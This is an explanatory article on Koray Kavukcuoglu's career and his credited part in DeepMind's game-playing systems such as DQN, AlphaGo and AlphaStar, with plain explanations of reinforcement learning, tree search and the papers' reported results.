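# Koray Kavukcuoglu's part in AlphaGo and DeepMind's other game-playing systems

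## Who Kavukcuoglu is and why DeepMind trained programs on games

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a computer scientist who has led Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, since August 2026. He joined in 2012, when it was a small London company, and worked there as it became famous for programs that learned to play games. The best known of these is AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Kavukcuoglu is one of twenty co-authors on the AlphaGo paper in *Nature*. He also contributed to other game-playing systems, including DQN, which learned Atari video games, and AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II. Large teams built most of these programs, so it is hard to judge any one author's contribution from a program's fame.

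### From New York University to the head of Google DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu's first two degrees were in aerospace engineering. He then moved to computer science for a doctorate at New York University, in the group of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He gives this account in the speaker notes to *Torch Future Plans*, a workshop he gave with Vasilache and Chopra. LeCun dates the doctorate to 2010 in a list of former students.

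His thesis, *Learning feature hierarchies for object recognition* (2010), is about training a computer to find useful features in unlabeled images. It starts from sparse coding, which describes an image as a combination of a few features from a large set. Finding the best few for each new image is slow, so Kavukcuoglu trained a second function to predict them directly. That made it practical to stack several layers of features, and he tested the result on images of objects, handwritten digits and pedestrians. AlphaGo later saved time in a loosely similar way, using networks to estimate what a long calculation would find. The technique is common in machine learning, though, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

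After his doctorate he went to the machine learning department of NEC Laboratories America, in Princeton, where he co-wrote Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet's *Torch7* (2011), a paper on a software toolkit for designing and training learning programs. He seems to have joined DeepMind in 2012. He kept working on Torch after the move, and its copyright notice, reproduced in slides from a seminar at AIST, a Japanese research institute, lists him under NEC for 2011 to 2012 and under DeepMind from 2012. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect*, also gives 2012 as the year he joined DeepMind, as a researcher. In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited him with 13 years at the laboratory, which would point to 2013. But in the same announcement, Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote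 "over 13 years", which is consistent with 2012.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, according to Albergotti. Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers), according to both Pichai and Google's staff biography, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*. He probably did so before becoming vice president of research, although the biography could be read to mean that he already held that title. DQN, which the biography credits to his team, first appeared in 2013, and he still described himself as a research scientist after Google bought DeepMind. By 2022 he was vice president of research and technology, the title given in *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile of him as a fellow.

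In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined a research leadership team that reported to Kavukcuoglu, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2023). Kavukcuoglu also took charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. He had become chief technology officer by June 2025, when Pichai gave him a second post as Google's chief AI architect. Albergotti, who reviewed Pichai's memo of 11 June, describes the job as bringing the laboratory's models into Google's products faster. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View, California, for the job.

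On 5 August 2026, Pichai announced that Kavukcuoglu would become senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai and responsible for the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He remained chief AI architect. Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) points out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. He was still in the post at the end of November, judging by Faridi (2026), *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*.

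The change was probably smaller in practice than on paper. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's message to staff supports this, at least for the main product. He told them that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

Whenever Google describes his research, it mentions DQN and WaveNet, a network that generates speech and other sound. Pichai named both in August 2026 and did not mention AlphaGo. The Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS* credits David Silver, another DeepMind researcher, with leading AlphaGo. People who praise Kavukcuoglu also tend to praise him as a manager. LeCun calls him a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power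 to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. The Royal Academy of Engineering likewise praises both his technical knowledge and his ability to run a large research organisation. Neither is a neutral judge, since LeCun is his former supervisor and the academy was honouring its own fellow.

### Why games

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general learning systems, programs that could learn many different tasks from experience without a programmer working out the solution to each. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Testing a program against that definition requires many environments, with goals that a computer can check, and games are an easy source of both.

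DeepMind wanted a general-purpose learning method, one that was not written for a single game and that its researchers could train afresh on other tasks. By contrast, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, built a great deal of chess knowledge into it by hand with help from chess masters, and it could not have played even a simple game like noughts and crosses.

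A game gives such a method a clear score. An Atari game shows points on the screen and a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so nobody has to judge whether the program did well. A program can also lose a million games and start again immediately each time, whereas a robot learning to walk wears out its joints and needs someone to pick it up when it falls. Computers can simulate most games much faster than people play them and run many copies at once, so a program can get years of practice in days.

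Games also let researchers compare a program's play with people's. Go has professional ranks, and StarCraft II has a public ladder of rated players. For Atari games, DeepMind could pay a tester to play and record the scores. Other people also designed these games for their own purposes, which makes it harder for researchers to pick a test that happens to suit their program.

Most problems outside games have no agreed score and cannot be restarted at will, and nobody has a perfect simulator for them. A program that masters a game has therefore shown that it can learn under unusually favorable conditions. People disagreed from the start about how much this showed about intelligence in general.

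### The basic ideas, in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to illustrate the main ideas behind the later systems. Suppose a program starts with only the rules and gets a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning means training the program by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. This is difficult because the reward comes only at the end of the game. If X loses after four moves, the program has to work out which of the four was the mistake, and it can do so only by playing many games and comparing them.

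A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and it usually assigns each move a probability. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, an untrained program might give each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9. Training raises the probability of moves that tend to lead to wins and lowers the others.

The value of a position is the average result to expect from it. If both sides move at random, X wins about 58.5% of games and O about 28.8%, with draws making up the rest. The empty board is then worth 0.585 − 0.288, or about +0.30, to X. Between two perfect players every game is a draw, and the same empty board is worth 0. So a value always assumes some way of playing, and a program must keep revising its estimates as its policy improves. One simple way is to nudge the old estimate toward each new result:

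new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Here α is a small number that sets the step size. With α at 0.1, a win moves an estimate of 0.30 up to 0.37, and a loss moves it down to 0.17. A program can also keep a value for each move in a position, instead of one for the whole position. Researchers write each move's value as Q, hence the name DQN, short for Deep Q-Network.

In noughts and crosses the program could store all this in a table, because play can reach only 5,478 different positions. Go has around 2 × 10^170 legal positions, too many for any table, so a Go program uses a neural network instead, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. For noughts and crosses, the network's input could be nine numbers, one per square: 1 for the program's own mark, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds the results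 and passes the sums through several layers to produce an output. A training procedure compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Because the network uses the same weights for every position, training on one board also changes its output on similar boards, including boards it wasn't trained on. Given a position, a policy network outputs a probability for each possible move, and a value network predicts who will win.

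In supervised learning from human games, researchers train a network to predict the moves people made in recorded games, treating those moves as the right answers. This quickly produces a sensible player, but the network also copies people's mistakes. If the people in the records overlook a threat in 30% of games, a network that predicts them well will give that mistake a probability of about 30%.

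Self-play doesn't need the records. The program plays against current or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. At first both sides win only by accident. Then X learns to complete a row whenever it can, so O has to learn to block. This pushes X to learn to make two threats at once, which O can't stop with a single block. Earlier versions are useful opponents because a program that plays only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older style of play.

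The last idea is tree search, which means looking ahead before moving. The possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those replies branch out like a tree. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, and a computer can check them all. Go offers about 250 moves at each turn and a game often lasts 150 turns or more, so a Go program can check only some of them. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many continuations. Each simulation starts from the current board and favours moves that have done well so far or that earlier simulations have hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the result, either with a value network or by playing the game out quickly to the end. It then averages that estimate into the value of every position along the path. In noughts and crosses, if O already has two in a row, the simulations in which X ignores the threat mostly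 end in losses for X, so nearly all later simulations try the blocking square. The program finally plays the move it has explored most.

Networks and search work better together. A policy network reduces the number of moves the search has to examine, and a value network lets it evaluate positions without following each line to the end of the game.

### The systems in order

DeepMind combined these parts differently from one system to the next and left some out of certain systems. Each date is when the system was first published or shown publicly, with the date of any later journal paper in brackets. The Royal Society counts the 2017 *Nature* paper as part of the AlphaZero project, but DeepMind called the program in that paper AlphaGo Zero.

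- December 2013: DQN, which learned Atari games from the screen image and the score (*Nature*, February 2015).
- January 2016: AlphaGo, which learned Go from human games and then from self-play, in *Nature*.
- October 2017: AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play alone, in *Nature*.
- December 2017: AlphaZero, a single method for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess (*Science*, December 2018).
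- July 2018: the Quake III Capture the Flag agents, which learned to play in teams in a three-dimensional video game (*Science*, May 2019).
- January 2019: AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, where players act in real time and see only part of the map (*Nature*, October 2019).
- November 2019: MuZero, which learned board games and Atari games without a copy of the rules to plan with (*Nature*, December 2020).

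## What the papers credit him with

The *Nature* papers on DQN, AlphaGo and AlphaStar each end with a contribution statement, a paragraph that uses the authors' initials to list who did what. These statements are the best evidence of Kavukcuoglu's part in the games work because they were written at the time and name particular tasks. But the authors write them themselves, keep the categories broad and don't specify anyone's share of the work. Someone credited with designing and training the networks could have spent a year on it or a few weeks.

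Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the hands-on work first and senior people last, so a name near the end doesn't necessarily mean a small contribution.

### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists Kavukcuoglu 18th of 20 authors. That place probably reflects seniority, because the paper's contributions statement credits the first author, David Silver, and the last five, including Kavukcuoglu, with managing and advising on the project.

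The statement divides the work into five tasks. Eight people designed and implemented the search, twelve designed and trained the neural networks, four built the framework for evaluating the program, six managed and advised on the project, and four wrote the paper. Kavukcuoglu is listed under neural networks and management. The only other person listed under both is Silver, who is listed under all five tasks.

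Kavukcuoglu did some technical work on AlphaGo, but he is not credited with any part in the search, the evaluation framework or the writing. The statement lists no technical work for half of the managers, including Hassabis, who appears only under management and writing.

The size of his technical part is much harder to judge, because AlphaGo had several networks, including a policy network and a value network, and the statement doesn't list who worked on which. In 2015, Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, without Kavukcuoglu, published a predecessor to the policy network that predicted experts' moves in Go. All four are among the twelve people credited with AlphaGo's networks, so the policy network's design probably owed more to them than to him.

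His management role is also unclear, because the AlphaGo statement groups managing and advising together. He founded DeepMind's deep learning team, so he may have supervised some of the people who trained the networks, but neither the paper nor Google's biography of him confirms this.

The paper's credits cover only the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, so they can't show who improved the program for the more famous match against Lee Sedol. *Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015, a month after the Fan Hui match, and accepted it on 5 January 2016, two months before the Lee Sedol match.

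### DQN

Kavukcuoglu's part in DQN was clearly larger. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) marks three of its 19 authors, Volodymyr Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and Silver, in that order, as equal contributors. Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis were also its two corresponding authors, the people who answer questions about a paper.

This statement also has five categories. Ten people worked out the problem and the technical framework, four developed and tested the algorithms, nine created the testing platform, four managed the project and nine wrote the paper. Kavukcuoglu is in every category except the testing platform, and nobody else is in more than three. He is also the only person who both worked on the algorithms and managed the project.

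His initials come first in the list of writers, which doesn't follow the order of names at the top of the paper. This may mean he did more of the writing than Mnih, but the paper doesn't explain the order, so it is only weak evidence.

Kavukcuoglu was the second of seven authors on the first DQN paper, in 2013. DQN also has a small link to his work before DeepMind. Each hidden layer of the network ends with a rectifier, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The 2015 DQN paper cites two sources for this, a 2009 study of object recognition by Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun and a later paper by two other researchers.

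The papers don't show that DQN was mainly Kavukcuoglu's invention. Mnih is first author of both, and the 2015 statement credits Mnih, Silver and Kavukcuoglu with the concept, the algorithms and the writing. Most likely, the three were joint principal authors and Kavukcuoglu also helped to run the project.

### AlphaStar

The printed credits for AlphaStar list him only as a manager. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) places him 39th of 42 authors. The last eight names are the project's five managers (Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis, Katrina McKinney, Oliver Smith and Chris Apps), its two advisers, and Silver, who led the team with Oriol Vinyals.

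The statement lists 31 people who designed and built AlphaStar, including Apps but not Kavukcuoglu. That category is so broad that his absence probably means he did little or no direct technical work on the program. He isn't listed among the advisers, the writers or the team's leaders either.

A missing name can also be a mistake. In the manuscript DeepMind released, one of the 42 authors, Yuhuai Wu, doesn't seem to appear in any category. An oversight is less likely in Kavukcuoglu's case, because the statement does list him under management.

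His credits in the three papers compare as follows:

| | DQN (2015) | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaStar (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in author list | 2nd of 19 | 18th of 20 | 39th of 42 |
| Equal contributor | Yes, one of 3 | No | No |
| Technical work | Concept (one of 10), algorithms (one of 4) | Neural networks (one of 12) | None |
| Management | One of 4 | One of 6, including advisers | One of 5 |
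| Writing | One of 9 | No | No |

He was already managing on DQN, but over the three papers his technical work shrank and then disappeared. This looks like a researcher gradually becoming a full-time manager, which fits Albergotti's account of his career, though three papers are a small sample of what he did in those years.

### The other game papers

He is an author on at least three more papers in this line of work. One is the 2016 paper on A3C, a method that trains an agent by running many copies of it in parallel. The reference list of *IMPALA* (2018) lists eight authors for that paper, with Mnih first and Kavukcuoglu last. *IMPALA* itself, by Lasse Espeholt and colleagues, describes a way to spread reinforcement learning over many machines, and Kavukcuoglu is its last author too. He is second to last on the 2019 *Science* paper about the Quake III Capture the Flag agents.

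Senior authors usually take these places in the author list, so he probably supervised or advised on the work. The author order can't show whether he also contributed to the algorithms. A3C and IMPALA both appeared at a machine learning conference, where papers rarely include a statement of what each author did.

AlphaStar's training drew on both methods. Vinyals and colleagues used an algorithm similar to the one in A3C. They took from IMPALA a way of updating the network while games are still running, and a correction called V-trace for learning from games that an older version of the agent played. Kavukcuoglu co-authored the A3C and IMPALA papers, but he has no technical credit on AlphaStar itself.

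DQN and AlphaGo are linked in the same way, but more loosely. Silver and colleagues cite DQN, along with image classification and face recognition, as examples of the success of deep convolutional networks, a type of network designed for images. They say that they used a similar architecture for Go. Many people were using such networks by then, so DQN was at most one influence among several. A citation also can't show which of a paper's authors had the idea.

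Kavukcuoglu is not an author of the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, the *Science* paper on AlphaZero or the *Nature* paper on MuZero. DeepMind still listed managers as authors on these papers. Four of the six people who managed and advised on AlphaGo (Silver, Hassabis, Thore Graepel and Timothy Lillicrap) are on all three, and only Kavukcuoglu and Madeleine Leach are on none.

His absence therefore suggests that he had no substantial part in those projects. As a senior figure at the laboratory, he may still have influenced them, for instance through decisions about staff or computing time, which wouldn't normally make him an author. It is more accurate to judge his part in each system separately, although people often treat AlphaGo and its successors as a single achievement. The papers don't credit him with AlphaGo Zero's step to self-play alone or MuZero's step to planning without being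 given the rules.

### Research software

Author lists can also leave out work on the tools a project depends on. Kavukcuoglu co-wrote the Torch7 toolkit before he joined DeepMind, which adopted it. In April 2016, he wrote on Google's research blog that Torch7 had been DeepMind's main research platform for nearly four years and announced that the laboratory would move to TensorFlow, Google's own machine learning software.

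DQN falls within that period, and DeepMind released its code as a Torch7 program, but Torch7 is not among the 33 works that Mnih and colleagues cite. So the paper doesn't credit Kavukcuoglu for helping to make software that DQN ran on. It doesn't credit Torch7's other developers either, so his work on Torch7 adds only a little to his personal claim on the result. Most of the work on the first AlphaGo falls in the same years and may also have relied on Torch7, but the dates alone can't establish that.

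### Later accounts of his role

When Pichai and Hassabis announced his promotion in August 2026, Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu had "led the way on breakthroughs like WaveNet and DQN". For DQN, the 2015 paper's credits broadly support this, since they list Kavukcuoglu as an equal contributor and one of the project's managers. But Pichai doesn't mention Mnih and Silver, who are also listed as equal contributors. Google's biography is worded a bit more carefully and credits Kavukcuoglu's team.

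Pichai was introducing a new head of the laboratory and had good reason to be generous, so his failure to mention AlphaGo is a weak sign that Kavukcuoglu's part in it was modest. The contribution statement also suggests this.

LeCun's praise of Kavukcuoglu as an engineer and research manager also fits the path from DQN to AlphaStar, though Constantin only paraphrases it. LeCun trained him and can judge his engineering, but he led AI research at Facebook, a competitor, so he is a poor source on how DeepMind's teams divided their work.

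People who have worked with Kavukcuoglu at Google can judge him as a manager better than readers of the papers can. The Information interviewed nine current and former employees and describes him as an "indispensable fixer", the person Google's co-founder Sergey Brin messages when a team needs AI chips or an employee needs to change departments. It also credits him with handling the big egos at the laboratory. Its account covers his recent work on Google's AI models, years after AlphaStar, so it can't fill the gaps in the papers' credits for the games.

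## How the systems worked and what the experiments found

### DQN

The only information DQN received about each game was the picture on the screen, the score, the number of lives left and the number of actions available. This didn't include which action fired a gun or moved a paddle.

In the 2015 version by Mnih and colleagues, the program shrank each frame to 84 by 84 gray pixels and stacked the four most recent frames to show which way things were moving. The network passed this stack through three convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns all over the picture, and then through an ordinary layer. It then output a Q for each possible action, which here means the total future reward to expect if the program takes that action and then plays as well as possible. At first the program chose every action at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions fell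 to 10%, and the rest of the time the program took the action with the highest Q.

Training used this rule:

target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

error = (target − Q of the action taken)²

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network gives an action a Q of 2.5, the action earns a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has a Q of 2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so training moves the 2.5 slightly toward 2.98. This resembles the update for noughts and crosses, except that the program uses its own next estimate instead of waiting for the result of the game.

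Learning from its own estimates can make a network unstable, so DQN used experience replay: it stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, which kept long runs of nearly identical screens from dominating. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already used this method. DQN also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, updated only at intervals, because otherwise raising one estimate would often raise its own target too. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis wrote that performance deteriorated severely when they switched replay off.

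DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a separate network on each, so only the learning method was general-purpose. Each network trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The team chose the settings by testing them on five of the games. During training, it also counted every gain in score as at most +1, which made it easier to use the same settings across games but hid the difference between large and small gains.

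For comparison, a professional games tester practiced each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds. Mnih and colleagues set random play at 0% and the tester's score at 100%, and treated 75% as human level. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that DQN reached human level in "almost half" of the games, probably because he required 100%.

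The results ranged from 2,539% on Video Pinball to 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires much longer plans. On Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall and send the ball behind the wall, where it knocked out many bricks. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no program succeeded on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection until 2020.

### AlphaGo

DQN chose each action without looking ahead. AlphaGo added a search, guided by four trained components that Silver and colleagues built in sequence.

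The first was the supervised policy network, which had 13 layers and learned to predict moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. A larger version than the one in the match program predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. It averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position. The match version took 5 milliseconds and predicted the expert's move 55.4% of the time. When the team used the larger version in AlphaGo's search, the program won only 5% of games against the match version.

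The second component, the fast rollout policy, also predicted human moves, but with a simple formula over small local patterns instead of a deep network. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, so the program could use it to play a position out to the end of the game.

The third was the reinforcement-learning policy network. It started as a copy of the supervised network and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training adjusted its weights in this direction:

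change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of the log-probability of the move played)

Because z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This made good moves in lost games less likely too, but such errors tend to average out over many games, and this network played 1.28 million. It won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

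The fourth component was the value network. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized their results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the reinforcement-learning policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

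During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, a simulation followed the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average result so far and u is a bonus:

u ∝ P / (1 + N)

P is the probability the supervised policy gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus directs early simulations to moves a strong human player might choose, then shrinks for each move as the search gathers evidence about it.

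When a simulation reached a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and the fast rollout policy played the game out once to give a result z. The program combined them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

In the match program, λ was 0.5. Suppose the value network's estimate v for a leaf is 0.6 and the rollout from it ends in a loss, so z is −1. Then V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. A single rollout is noisy, and here it makes a promising position look slightly bad. If another simulation of the same move reaches a leaf with the same v but the rollout ends in a win, that leaf gets 0.8, and the move's average rises to 0.3. Averaging over thousands of simulations greatly reduces the noise.

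AlphaGo used a policy network trained on human games to decide which moves to examine. This supervised policy worked better inside the search than the reinforcement-learning policy, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, which judged the positions those moves led to, worked better when it learned from the stronger policy's self-play games.

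One experiment compared versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed, using the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The complete program on one machine rated 2,890. Removing the value network lowered its rating to 2,416, and removing rollouts instead lowered it to 2,177. The supervised policy, playing alone without search, rated 1,517. The best rival program, Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, so AlphaGo was still stronger with either method of evaluating positions removed.

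In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they played with less time, but he and DeepMind had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

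### From DQN to AlphaStar

Replay had made DQN stable, but it used a lot of memory and restricted researchers to methods that can learn from an older policy's games. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) presented methods that worked without replay. In A3C, the best of them, 16 copies of the agent played at once on a single computer and updated one shared network. The copies were usually in different parts of the game, so their combined experience was varied, as it had been with replay.

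A3C is an actor-critic method: the actor is a policy and the critic estimates values. After a few steps of play, each copy calculated the advantage of what it had done:

advantage = (rewards received + estimated value of the new position) − estimated value of the old position

As in DQN, γ discounts later terms. If the critic's first estimate is 2 and the rewards plus its new estimate come to 3, the advantage is +1, and training makes the actions taken more likely.

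After four days of training on 16 processor cores, the best A3C agents averaged 623% of the human score over 57 Atari games, while DQN averaged 121.9% after eight days on a GPU. A few games with very high scores inflate these averages. The A3C agents' median was 112.6%, well above DQN's 47.5% but below the 127.6% of an improved DQN that replayed its more useful stored experiences more often.

*IMPALA* used many machines. Its actors only played games and sent records of them to a central learner, which could process them in large batches. The system handled 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as A3C on one machine. But the learner had usually updated its policy by the time a record arrived, so it was learning from games played with a slightly older version of the policy.

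V-trace corrects for this by giving each action a weight:

w = min(1, π / μ)

Here π is the probability the current policy gives the action, and μ is the probability the older policy gave it. If the older policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the action counts for one fifth. If the numbers are the other way round, the ratio is 5, and V-trace cuts it to 1 to stop a rare action from dominating the update. The new target for the value of a position is then:

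V₀ + w₀δ₀ + γw₀w₁δ₁ + γ²w₀w₁w₂δ₂ + …

V₀ is the current estimate, and each δ is the prediction error at one step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next position, minus the value predicted. Because the weights multiply, later errors count for less the more the two policies differ. On one laser-tag task, agents scored 31.3 on average with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction.

*IMPALA* also trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once, whereas DQN used a separate network for each game. The single network reached a median of 59.7% of the human score, although networks specializing in one game did far better on average. On 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, a single network scored 46.5%, slightly better than the 44.5% scored by 30 networks that each specialized in one task.

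*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes a population of agents that trained together to play Capture the Flag, a team game, in the first-person shooter Quake III. The agents received only pixels and game points as input. Wins gave feedback only rarely, so each agent also learned its own internal rewards for events during the game. In a tournament, the agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

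AlphaStar combined *IMPALA*'s central learner with an actor-critic method like A3C's. It also used each record twice, a limited form of the replay used in DQN. But StarCraft II has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, so an older and a newer policy rarely choose the same actions for long. V-trace's multiplied weights then shrink toward zero, so the agent learns little from later events.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept V-trace for the policy but trained the value estimates with TD(λ), an older method that blends short-range and long-range predictions and makes no such correction. They also added UPGO, a new method that reinforces stretches of play that went better than expected. In an ablation against fixed opponents, the average win rate was 49% with V-trace alone, 73% with TD(λ) added and 82% with UPGO as well. Letting the value network see the opponent's side of the game during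 training mattered even more. Without that information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a problem that a better update rule didn't solve. A program trained by ordinary self-play may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and end up back at rock. To address this, AlphaStar used league training, in which a group of agents played one another and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the pool of opponents.

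The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which tried to beat everyone. They played more often against opponents they tended to lose to. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. In a smaller experiment, main agents alone reached a test rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

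AlphaStar also depended heavily on human games. Each agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty for drifting away from human play, and the main agents sometimes earned rewards for following the build orders people had used, meaning the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect by adding these uses one at a time:

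| Use of human data | Test rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar rated below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which rates 418 on a scale where a program that never acts rates 0. Starting from imitation wasn't enough either, because reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play while it trained. AlphaStar therefore didn't repeat AlphaGo Zero's achievement in Go of succeeding without human data. But the experiment used one map, one race and a limited amount of training, so it doesn't prove that self-play alone could never have worked.

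DeepMind first showed AlphaStar to the public in January 2019, presenting exhibition matches it had played in December 2018. It won all ten games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, but the conditions favored it. This preliminary version didn't have to move a camera around the map, had looser limits on its actions, and played only one race on one map. Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. In a further game, a prototype that did have to move the camera lost to Komincz.

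The version of AlphaStar in the 2019 *Nature* paper played under tighter limits. It had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It reacted after a delay of about 110 milliseconds, and could respond late to a surprise because it decided in advance when to look next. It still had some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Wünsch judged the conditions fair, though he was by then an author of the paper. The action limit probably didn't weaken AlphaStar much, because agents trained without one did worse in an ablation.

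DeepMind tested this version on Battle.net, the game's official online service, using anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and on average ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. This was a much stronger test than the show matches, but opponents mostly didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and had little chance to study how it played. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the test didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

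## Were the games steps toward general intelligence? Statements and outside tests

People who call these programs steps toward general intelligence can mean three different things:

- The method is general-purpose, so researchers can train it afresh on another task.
- The skill transfers, so a program that has learned one task can use what it learned on a new one.
- The work brings AGI nearer, because a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities will need ideas that came out of it.

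DQN is evidence of a general-purpose method, but not of transfer between games, because DeepMind trained the same design from scratch for each Atari game. A general-purpose method could still contribute little to AGI, so a claim of progress toward AGI needs separate evidence.

Among the papers Kavukcuoglu co-authored, *IMPALA* probably has the best evidence of transfer. One network trained on 30 tasks did slightly better than 30 networks trained on one task each, which suggests that training on some tasks helped with others. But the experiment couldn't show how the network would handle a new task, because it had been trained on all 30.

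### What DeepMind claimed

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, it claimed only that the method was general-purpose. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, hoped that the techniques could one day help with problems like climate modeling and the analysis of complex diseases. In the *Nature* paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo gave hope of human-level performance in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains". Researchers had already applied Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in computer Go, to scheduling, planning and other problems. That precedent is a decent reason to expect AlphaGo's method to spread too, but AlphaGo itself could only play Go.

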